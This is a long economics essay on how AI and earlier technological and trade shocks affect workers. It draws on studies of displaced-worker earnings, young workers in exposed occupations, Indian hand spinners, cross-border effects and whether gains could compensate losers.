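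The table shows average yearly earnings for workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981, in 1987 dollars.

| | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–1979 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

By 1986 the displaced workers earned about $2,100 a year less than they had in the 1970s, while the pay of similar workers had risen by about $3,100. Relative to those workers, they had lost about $5,200 a year, or 24% of their earlier earnings. The average loss for everyone in the study was about 25% five years after the job ended, and the losses showed little sign of shrinking.

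Workers lost some earnings before the layoff, as struggling firms cut overtime and pay, but most of the loss came after they had found new jobs. Even those rehired in the same industry lost a great deal, which means that much of the loss was tied to their old employer. For example, they may have known its machines well or earned more there than the going rate.

The 25% estimate of average losses is probably too low because Jacobson and colleagues left out the workers who never appeared in Pennsylvania's pay records again, about a quarter of those displaced. Some had moved away or become self-employed and others had stopped working, but the records don't show which workers did which. Counting them all as earning nothing would have raised the average loss by about 15 percentage points.

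Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed men across the whole country for longer, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. The men were 50 or younger, had at least three years with their employer, and lost their jobs when a firm with 50 or more employees cut at least 30% of its workforce. Davis and von Wachter added up 20 years of lost earnings, discounting by 5% a year because money now is worth more than money later. A dollar lost in the twentieth year therefore counts as 38 cents.

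The average man displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his previous earnings. When unemployment was above 8%, he lost 2.8 years' worth. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000. NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* puts the average loss at $77,557 in 2000 dollars and notes that men with longer tenure lost more.

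A technology that displaced enough people to raise unemployment might therefore cost each of them more than one that displaced only a few. This is an extrapolation, because unemployment in those years rose during recessions, when spending fell, whereas automation could put people out of work while spending was strong and employers elsewhere were hiring.

These figures describe the serious cases, and most job losses are less damaging. Davis and von Wachter calculate that American employers lay off about 9 million people every quarter, and many, perhaps most, suffer little financial harm. But standard economic models have trouble reproducing the serious cases. The best model Davis and von Wachter tested predicted losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the model they use for AI, which assumes that a displaced office worker who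 finds a job in another field immediately earns the same as everyone already there.

### When the old occupation wants new skills

Mass layoffs have many causes, so the Pennsylvania figures don't measure the effect of technology. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tried to isolate that effect. They used a database of nearly all American online job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers wanted in each occupation had changed, especially computer and software skills. They then tested whether people who lost jobs in fast-changing occupations suffered larger falls in pay.

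Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. For example, a draughtsman who has drawn by hand for twenty years may keep his job while his colleagues move to design software. If the firm closes, the other jobs for draughtsmen all require software he has never used. He can take a job that needs only the skills he has, but such jobs pay less.

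Technology can therefore make a layoff much more expensive for the worker without having caused it. Some of the cost also stays hidden as long as people keep their jobs. For example, if AI is changing what employers want from accountants, the accountants may not find out until the next recession, when some of them lose their jobs and have to look for new ones.

### Places hit by Chinese imports

Competition from Chinese factories is the most closely studied case of an economic change whose losses fell on particular places, though it was not automation. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. A town that made furniture faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. Imports might also have risen because American factories were failing for other reasons, so the paper based its estimates on China's exports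 to other rich countries.

"The China Syndrome" (2013) found that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In the affected places, more people were unemployed or had stopped looking for work, wages outside manufacturing fell, and few people moved away.

For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, yearly household earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Public transfers rose by about $58 per resident. Residents include children and pensioners, so the increase comes to perhaps $90 per working-age adult, or about a sixth of the lost earnings. Most of it came through medical benefits, disability insurance, pensions and other general programmes. Payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress had created for workers displaced by imports, rose by about 23 cents per resident.

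The study compares places with one another, so it leaves out anything that benefited them all equally, such as cheaper clothes and toys. Because a family in the furniture town also got these cheaper goods, it lost less compared with a world without the imports than it did compared with other towns.

In 2025 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues published *Places versus People*, which used records of individual workers and their employers up to 2019. After 2010 the number of jobs in the affected places more than recovered, although the share of adults in work stayed low. The new jobs were mostly in fairly low-paid services such as health care, education, shops and hotels. They went mainly to young adults who had been children when the factories closed and to immigrants in their first American job, and seldom to former factory workers. Most former factory workers stayed in town and kept working,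 but they never fully made up their lost earnings.

A factory town could therefore recover even if a former machinist there had not. The telephone exchanges had the same split between newcomers and incumbents, but newcomers found work sooner than in the factory towns. Young women had other jobs soon after the exchange changed over, whereas newcomers' employment in the towns took more than a decade to recover.

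### Age, tenure, education and sex

The studies disagree about how much age affected losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), a second paper by Jacobson and colleagues on the Pennsylvania data, found that losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local job market and the worker's former industry. Among telephone operators, age made a large difference. The older operators suffered mainly by leaving work altogether, and the Pennsylvania sample dropped anyone who did that, which may partly explain the disagreement.

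Studies also seem to disagree about how tenure affects losses. Long-serving men lost the most after mass layoffs, but *Trade Adjustment* (2014), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, followed individual workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports and found that those with short tenure and low pay lost the most. High earners moved to other firms and lost little. The import study includes workers whether or not they were laid off, which may explain the difference. Workers with short tenure may have lost their jobs more often, while those with long tenure lost more when laid off.

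There is less evidence on education. The Pennsylvania records listed only sex and year of birth, so they cannot show whether a degree helped. They also don't separate shorter hours from lower hourly pay, so they cannot distinguish people who could only find part-time work from people whose skills had lost value.

### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence on AI concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and tracks employment in each.

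Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

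Employers in occupations exposed to AI have mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them. Layoffs and resignations fell at least as much in those occupations as elsewhere. Base pay has hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. The loss therefore usually falls on someone who never got the job, as it did on the young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

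AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how employers and workers use it. Anthropic publishes data on the use of its model Claude that separate conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which Claude helps them do it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising in those where AI mostly helps. Workers over 40 in the second group also did slightly better than workers of the same age in other occupations.

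Young women's employment has fallen more steeply than young men's because more women work in occupations exposed to AI. Among young workers in the most exposed group, employment has fallen since 2022 by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but only 7% to 9% in the South and Midwest. Experience also seems to protect workers less in occupations that few graduates enter. Among these occupations, the employment gap between the exposed and the unexposed extends to workers aged about 30.

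Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused any of this. They tested other explanations and found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for remote work, and is almost unchanged when they allow for higher interest rates. However, Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that remote work accounts for much of the gap.

Education and the choice of data make a bigger difference. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed group than in the least exposed.

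| Data and period | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 percentage points |
| The same, allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs | 9 points |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
| National census survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points |
| ADP, professional, information and financial services only, 2022 to 2024 | 23 points |
| National census survey, the same services, 2022 to 2024 | 21 points |

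The halving in the second row is hard to interpret. If graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic, the smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI is best at the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

The national survey is a more serious problem for the 19% figure, because the survey's 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The survey and the ADP data agree closely about office industries. They disagree mainly about education, health and government, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing well. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Until somebody explains the rest, the 19% figure describes firms that use ADP and shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

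The timing is also hard to interpret because occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when their lead over the least exposed grew by about 13 points. Since the 2020 peak, they have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed. A simple return to normal would explain only the first 13 points. The other 17 took them well below their starting point, and most of that drop came after 2022.

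### Danish records and other studies that find little

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead surveys workers about its use. The latest survey covers 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, which allowed the study to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

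Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours by December 2024, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The first version of their study (2025) had ruled out effects larger than 1%. The result holds for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations studied. However, chatbots did change the work itself. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new kinds of work, such as checking what the AI had written.

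An average can still hide serious losses. If one worker in twelve lost 25% of their pay, as the displaced Pennsylvanians did, and everyone else's pay stayed the same, average pay would fall by about 2%. Studying chatbot users may also miss these losses, since the people whose work AI has replaced may not be the ones using it.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has been falling in Denmark too. If AI were the cause, the fall should be larger at workplaces that encourage employees to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between these workplaces and others, either in total employment or in which workers joined or left.

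This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American decline, but it isn't conclusive. An employer may put off hiring a trainee before buying any AI because it expects to need fewer trainees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a problem with comparing firms. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves became common later, and the American gap has widened since.

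Several other studies find little or no effect of AI on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Chandar, by Gimbel and colleagues, and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, none of whom found widespread job losses in exposed occupations. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Many of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI, but few thought it had changed how many people they employed. By contrast, Tucker found a similar pattern for young workers in US government records, and Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

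Most of these results are compatible. The studies that find no effect mainly look at all workers together, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report no general displacement when they do the same. The main disagreement is about why young people in jobs exposed to AI are doing badly. AI is plausibly part of the reason, but nobody has yet isolated its effect.

### A small effect on the whole economy

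The overall figures for the American economy are neither alarming nor especially good. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already work.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 15,000 a quarter, or about one for every 600 of the 9 million layoffs a quarter that Davis and von Wachter calculated. The count depends on what companies announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not mention its role. The count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. Goldman estimates that data centres have meanwhile added 319,000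 construction jobs above the usual trend, but few people laid off from jobs such as copywriting will have taken them.

Even the large gap in the ADP data would barely show in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If employment in that exposed group had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment in the sample would be at most 1.2% higher. Unemployment figures also exclude graduates who go back to university or give up looking for work.

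A small effect today is also a poor predictor of the eventual effect, because automation may start slowly and then speed up, as in Levy Yeyati's model. The table uses that model's curve, with a speed of 0.5, to compare two hypothetical futures. AI eventually displaces 2% of workers in one and 20% in the other, but in both it has displaced 0.5% so far.

| Share of workers displaced | Mild transition | Severe transition |
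|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| In one year | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| In five years | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| In ten years | 2.0% | 15.8% |

After a year the two differ by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for the monthly unemployment survey to detect. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about their scenarios for 2030, which hardly diverge before the end of 2027. Treating the calm of 2026 as proof that AI is harmless is the same mistake as treating the 19% gap as proof of a coming collapse.

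### Data that could tell the two apart

The age at which the gap stops is one figure that would distinguish a mild transition from a severe one sooner than the unemployment rate would. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap is 5 to 7 percentage points, and only one of the two ADP samples gives an estimate that clearly differs from zero. If the gap closed as employers redesigned their junior jobs, that would suggest a mild transition. If it spread to people in their thirties and forties, and employers moved from not hiring to dismissing workers, a severe transition would become much more likely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the employment figures by age and exposure to AI.

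Anthropic (2026) suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment, the labour share and the number of people who have stopped looking for work. Its policy framework distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the job market settles, from a lasting fall in the demand for labour. The labour share is a poor warning signal on its own because it was falling long before AI. A fall in real pay among experienced workers in exposed occupations would be a better signal, particularly if pay elsewhere kept rising.

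The most useful data would follow individuals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of every worker in the country, with age and occupation, because a fall in jobs at ADP's clients may only mean that young people are working for other firms. Records like Pennsylvania's could show whether a customer service agent who lost her job in 2025 had regained her old pay by 2030, and whether a graduate whom nobody hired in 2024 caught up with classmates who found work. Researchers would need to link those records to data on which employers use AI and for what, as the Danish study does, and continue them for much longer than two years.

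New kinds of work are harder to measure than established ones, because official lists of occupations take years to include them. Young people who would once have become telephone operators found other jobs largely because offices that had never had a secretary began to hire one. Job advertisements could show early on whether employers are now creating similar entry-level jobs, and payroll records could show whether those jobs go to the young workers who would otherwise have become junior programmers and customer service agents.

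## How the costs fall between countries

When a machine in one country replaces workers in another, no single government can tax the winners to help the losers. English parishes had to support their own former hand spinners, however poorly, but spinners in Bengal who lost work to the same machines could not claim support from anyone in Lancashire.

### Indian spinners and weavers

In the early eighteenth century India was a major exporter of cloth. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) reports that by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost its entire export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain. Exports fell first, and India went from sending Britain about 1.36 million pieces of cotton cloth a year in 1800–1804 to only 193,000 in 1830–1834, according to Macmillan's *Cotton Textile Production and Consumption in India*. Broadberry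 and Gupta find that transport costs gave local producers an advantage within India until the 1860s. Railways and steamships then made it cheap to send factory cloth inland.

The table comes from Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, an Oxford thesis. Cloth is in millions of square yards.

| | 1820 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth woven in India | 1,066 | 1,035 | 801 | 1,695 | 5,894 |
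| Net imports of cloth | none | 825 | 1,332 | 2,118 | 535 |
| Imports as a share of cloth used | none | 44% | 62% | 56% | 8% |
| Hand spinners | 4.35 million | 4.54 million | 2.89 million | about 0.8 million | 0.81 million |
| Hand weavers | 2.65 million | 2.57 million | 1.68 million | 2.84 million | 2.10 million |

Macmillan's table implies that imports made up only a quarter of India's cloth market in 1861. All such figures are rough because nobody counted the country's cloth at the time.

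On these estimates, India lost about 3.7 million hand-spinning jobs after 1860, equal to 1.5% of its population of about 250 million. Far fewer people had earned something from spinning in Britain, 700,000, but they made up 8% of the population.

Weaving lost up to 900,000 jobs between 1860 and 1880 and then recovered. Weavers could buy cheap factory yarn, and many made patterned cloth, such as saris, that power looms produced badly. Nagar finds no fall in weavers' average earnings, measured in rice, between 1800 and 1940. Spinners had no similar niche, because factory yarn was as good as theirs or better.

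### Machines, colonial rule and other causes

Clingingsmith and Williamson place the worst of the decline between about 1750 and 1860, and attribute part of it to events inside India. The Mughal Empire was breaking up and droughts were becoming more common. Both made grain more expensive, which raised the cost of labour and made Indian cloth less competitive even before British machines had much effect.

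Nagar disputes the timing. Bengal's weavers used 23 to 25 million pounds of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and nearly 30 million in the decades after the British took power there in 1757. He finds no large, lasting fall before the 1860s. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Weaving could employ a shrinking share of a growing population without losing any jobs, and Nagar accepts that this probably happened.

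A similar problem affects the best-known estimate of lost jobs. *Identifying the woes of the cotton textile industry in Bengal* (Ray, 2009) calculates that about 563,000 workers there had lost their jobs by 1860. According to Nagar, this is the number of extra workers India would have needed to make all the imported cloth itself. Indians would have bought less cloth without cheap imports, so the figure is too high. *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940* (Roy, 2012) finds that the average Indian used more cloth even as production fell, so buyers were better off even though spinners were worse off.

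Indian nationalists blamed the decline on colonial rule. NCERT, which publishes India's official school textbooks, describes how British manufacturers pressed their government to tax imported cloth and persuaded the East India Company to sell British cloth in India. Ray agrees that British policy hurt Bengal's exports, but thinks British inventions explain the decline better.

Nagar tried to separate trade from technology by simulating an India closed to trade, with and without factory machines, and concludes that technology reduced employment more than trade did. By 1900, 133,000 workers in India's own mills spun more than three times as much yarn as 4.5 million hand spinners had in 1860. The separation is somewhat artificial, because the mills imported nearly all their machinery and a closed India could not have bought it. The simulation also leaves out an effect of colonial rule. India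 had free trade until the 1920s, and its people had no vote on whether to tax imports and spend the money on the spinners.

But Indians owned many of the mills, so some of the profits from replacing hand spinners stayed in India, unlike the profits on British cloth.

### How automation can make a whole country poorer

For much of the past fifty years, poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones, first in factories and later in offices. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $1.20 for each customer it helps, then switches to software that costs 80 cents. The Philippines loses the full $1.20, while the bank and its customers save 40 cents and the other 80 cents goes to an AI company and the owners of its data centres.

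When a supermarket replaces its cashiers with machines, their lost wages usually become someone else's income in the same country, where the government can tax it. When a foreign bank replaces its call-center agents in the Philippines, the Philippine government loses the tax on their pay and cannot tax the bank's savings. The agents look for other jobs, which lowers pay for people who never worked for a foreign company. The country also earns fewer dollars to pay for imported fuel and food.

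Economists call the price of a country's exports relative to its imports its terms of trade. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could worsen the terms of trade of countries that export cheap labour, and leave whole nations poorer. In their model, world output depends on capital and labour:

**output = capital<sup>α</sup> × labour<sup>1 − α</sup>**

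Here α is capital's share of income, which automation raises. In the table's example, two countries have equal amounts of labour, but one owns all the capital. Overall, there are three units of capital for each unit of labour, and capital's share rises from 40% to 50%. The units are defined so that the old and new methods are equally productive with one unit of capital per unit of labour.

| | Before | Soon after | Once capital has adjusted |
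|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $1,000 billion | $1,116 billion | $1,557 billion |
| Country with capital | $700 billion | $837 billion | $1,168 billion |
| Country with labour only | $300 billion | $279 billion | $389 billion |

At first the poorer country loses $21 billion and the richer one gains $137 billion. The richer country could cover the loss with 15% of its gain, or 2.5% of its new income. A government could arrange this within its own country through taxes and benefits, but a transfer between countries would have to be voluntary. It would also be more than seven times as large, relative to income, as the aid rich countries gave in 2024, which was about 0.33% of their national income.

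In the last column, investors have almost doubled the capital stock, bringing its return back to the original level, and the poorer country is 30% richer than before. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this recovery may not happen if land or minerals are scarce, because the owners of those resources may receive the gains instead. Even if it does happen, inequality between the two countries increases, with the richer country's income rising from 2.3 times the poorer one's to 3 times.

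Countries that export raw materials face a similar risk if AI helps factories use less of them. An oil exporter could lose much of the income it uses to import food. China, by contrast, may benefit because its economy no longer depends so heavily on cheap labour.

The model assumes competitive markets, but the AI industry may not be competitive. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a few very large companies to serve the whole world, and say that most of the market power in AI is in the United States and China. The governments of these countries share in the profits, so they have little reason to stop their companies from overcharging foreigners.

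Rich countries' immigration rules may also encourage too much automation. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that immigration limits keep low-skilled wages high in rich countries, even though low-skilled workers are abundant worldwide. Inventors then have a strong reason to replace these workers with machines. Once a machine exists, using it in a poor country costs little, so a worker in Dhaka may lose a job to a machine designed to save on wages in Ohio.

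### Are poor countries less exposed?

A language model cannot do most of the work in poor countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in rich countries were exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. These figures include jobs in which AI would help the worker.

Poor countries may also have the most to gain from cheap expertise, because they have so few experts. Diagnostic software may help a rural clinic with no specialists more than a Boston hospital that already has them. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), lists disease screening without specialists, AI tutors and apps that identify crop pests among the benefits.

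Early trials support some of this. In 2025 the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, though patients did not clearly recover better. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in which pupils practised English with a chatbot. Those invited to join scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than pupils who were not, a large gain for such a short programme. Some of the gain may have come from extra teaching time, since the other pupils had no additional lessons.

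These benefits reach only people who can use the technology. AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, while in many low-income countries about one in twenty does. Schellekens adds that in Asia and the Pacific only a quarter of city dwellers and fewer than a fifth of rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions.

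Low exposure also limits the gains. Schellekens puts the productivity gain from AI at 3% to 5% in finance and under 1% in farming, so a country that depends on farming would gain less than one that depends on finance, even if both used AI equally well.

National averages don't show which places are most at risk. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and was still growing, according to its trade association. That was before AI agents became common, so the growth is weak evidence about the next few years. Schellekens considers call centres highly exposed and warns that Viet Nam and the Philippines lack the public money that rich countries can spend on retraining. He also finds that women are about twice as exposed to automation as men because of their clerical work.

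The case for optimism is therefore strongest for poor countries that never had much office work to lose. A farmer in Malawi might get a doctor's advice for the first time without any risk to her livelihood, while a call-centre agent in Manila might get the same advice but lose her salary, which the advice would not replace.

UNDP's central claim is that AI may end a fifty-year period in which many poor countries were catching up with rich ones. This claim and the claim that cheap expertise will help them catch up faster are both still forecasts. The trials measure errors and test scores over weeks or months, not national income, and nobody has yet measured a fall in a country's terms of trade caused by AI.

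### Sharing the gains across borders

The simplest way to compensate a poor country is to send it money. Many technology executives favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that they would welcome one if it covered all the world's citizens equally. No country has adopted such a plan.

Poor countries could also tax more of the profits that foreign companies earn from them. Multinationals can often shift their profits on paper to low-tax countries. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing each company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit, and a poor country has 4% of its users but only 1% of its sales, because users there pay less. The country could tax $400 million under a formula based on users, but $100 million under one based on sales.

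Governments have made some progress on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, and many began applying it in 2024. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the minimum tax's main cross-border rules, though a country can still apply the minimum to profits earned within its own borders. A companion plan would have let each country tax part of the profits the largest companies make from its own customers, but it stalled, and the United States withdrew its support in 2025. Members of the United Nations hope to finish a separate tax convention in 2027, but the United States has left those talks too.

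Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that developing countries form a joint competition authority. A single developing country has little power over a company worth more than its GDP, but they think a group could copy the European Union, which investigates American companies on behalf of all its members. They also propose weaker patent protection in poor countries, which would take little from inventors because they earn most of their money in rich ones. International agreements already let poor countries license some medicines without the patent holder's consent, but many lack the capacity to do so or give way to threats from richer countries. Patent reform would help less with AI, because a company can keep its model secret.

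Open models avoid that problem, since anyone can download and run them. Daily Tribune's *UNDP* (2026) reports that in March 2026 UNDP called for international cooperation on open models and safety so that AI would work as a "shared public good". Of these proposals, this one needs the least agreement between governments, and companies have already released many capable models. A clinic in Malawi would still need electricity, computers and staff who can use them. The American bank can also download the same model, which makes replacing the call centre in Manila even cheaper.

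## Whether the gains could pay for the losses

Inside one country, a single government can tax the people who gain from automation and pay the people who lose. Optimists argue that the gains will be large enough for this, so nobody needs to end up worse off. Their argument has four premises:

1. The winners gain more than the losers lose.
2. The government can tax the gain without destroying it.
3. The government will actually pay the losers.
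4. Money makes up for what the losers lost.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

In 1938 the British economist Roy Harrod discussed the repeal of the Corn Laws. Repeal gave consumers cheaper bread but cost landlords part of their rents. As the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* explains, Harrod argued that the country's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if economists treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Robbins thought economists had no right to assume this equality. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles.

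Nicholas Kaldor had just suggested getting round it by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Hicks adopted the idea, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose self-driving trucks are worth $50 million a year to a freight company and its customers and cost the drivers $30 million a year. The trucks pass the test by $20 million a year, even if the drivers receive nothing.

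The standard objection is that potential compensation helps nobody, since a driver can't pay his rent with money he never received. Kaldor considered actual payment "a political question" on which economists had no special authority. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Hicks didn't think losers should always receive compensation either, but he wanted reformers to say more explicitly how they would provide it. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, that compensation should count only if someone actually paid it.

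Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also give contradictory results, because a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose a country produces 10 loaves of bread and 8 yards of cloth. Adam prefers bread and has one loaf. Eve prefers cloth and has everything else. Production then changes to 8 loaves and 10 yards, and Eve ends up with one yard while Adam has everything else. The change passes the test because Adam could keep one loaf and give Eve the rest. She would then have two fewer loaves than at first but two more yards, which she prefers. Changing back also passes because Eve could then keep one yard and give Adam the rest. He would have two fewer yards than before the reversal but two more loaves, which he prefers.

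This contradiction arises when a change produces more of one thing and less of another, so it matters less for a technology that increases the output of nearly everything. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that the test is best treated as a test of efficiency. On that reading, a change that passes gives the economy more to share, but whether the drivers are better off depends on how the gains are shared.

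### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed estimate of what AI's winners and losers might gain and lose is in a working paper by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's institute in September 2026. They divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, from electricians to care assistants, do work that AI doesn't directly affect in the model.

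The table shows the three scenarios at the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are differences from the no-AI path.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | none | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
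| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total wages of cognitive workers | 0 | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers about AI's progress implied something close to the substantial scenario.

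In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output. But cognitive workers' total wages fall by almost a third, partly because their jobs pay less and partly because more than a fifth of those jobs disappear. Other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose, because demand for their work rises and former cognitive workers are slow to move into it.

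Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that GDP in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in the extreme scenario. Cognitive workers would have earned about $12.6 trillion without AI, so a 31% loss costs them about $3.9 trillion a year. That is roughly 9% of GDP in the extreme scenario, or about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

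Since GDP is $10.9 trillion higher, the government could in principle replace all of the cognitive workers' lost wages and leave $7 trillion of the gain for everyone else. Replacing their lost wages would take a transfer of about 1.6% of GDP in the substantial scenario and 0.1% in the modest one.

The gain is about 14 times the cognitive workers' loss in the modest scenario, five times in the substantial one and three times in the extreme one. More powerful AI therefore doesn't automatically make compensation easier. The extreme scenario produces much more output, but it also assumes that AI replaces workers more often and creates no new tasks for them.

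The size of the transfer also depends on how quickly employers cut pay when they need fewer cognitive workers. The first three columns below come from the paper's extreme scenario, and the last follows from its figures for pay, jobs and GDP.

| How quickly cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | about 12% of GDP |
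| Half of the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% | about 9% of GDP |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | about 8% of GDP |

In the top row, nearly every cognitive worker still has a job but needs a large top-up. In the bottom row, most are slightly better off, but nearly a quarter are out of work. Extending unemployment benefits would help the losers in the second case but miss most of them in the first.

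### Compensating labour as a whole

The economist Alex Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026), he asks how far the labour share could fall over ten years without making workers as a group poorer than they would have been without AI. He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. The answer is:

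**break-even labour share = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + growth with AI))<sup>10</sup>**

If AI raises growth to 5% a year, the economy is 34% larger after ten years than it would have been, and workers break even if labour's share of GDP is 45%. At 10% growth, the economy is more than twice as large, and they break even at 28%. If labour's actual share is lower, the difference is the share of GDP that would have to be transferred to workers to make up their loss.

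Tabarrok applies this to three simplified views of AI. The pessimist follows Acemoglu in expecting AI to replace few workers and add little to growth. The techno-optimist follows Amodei in expecting it to displace three quarters of labour income while growth rises sharply. The economic optimist expects automation to also create new work for people, and Tabarrok's own view is close to this one.

| | Annual growth | Break-even labour share | Actual labour share | Transfer needed |
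|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | about 59% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Economic optimist | 4.1% | about 49% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | about 28% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

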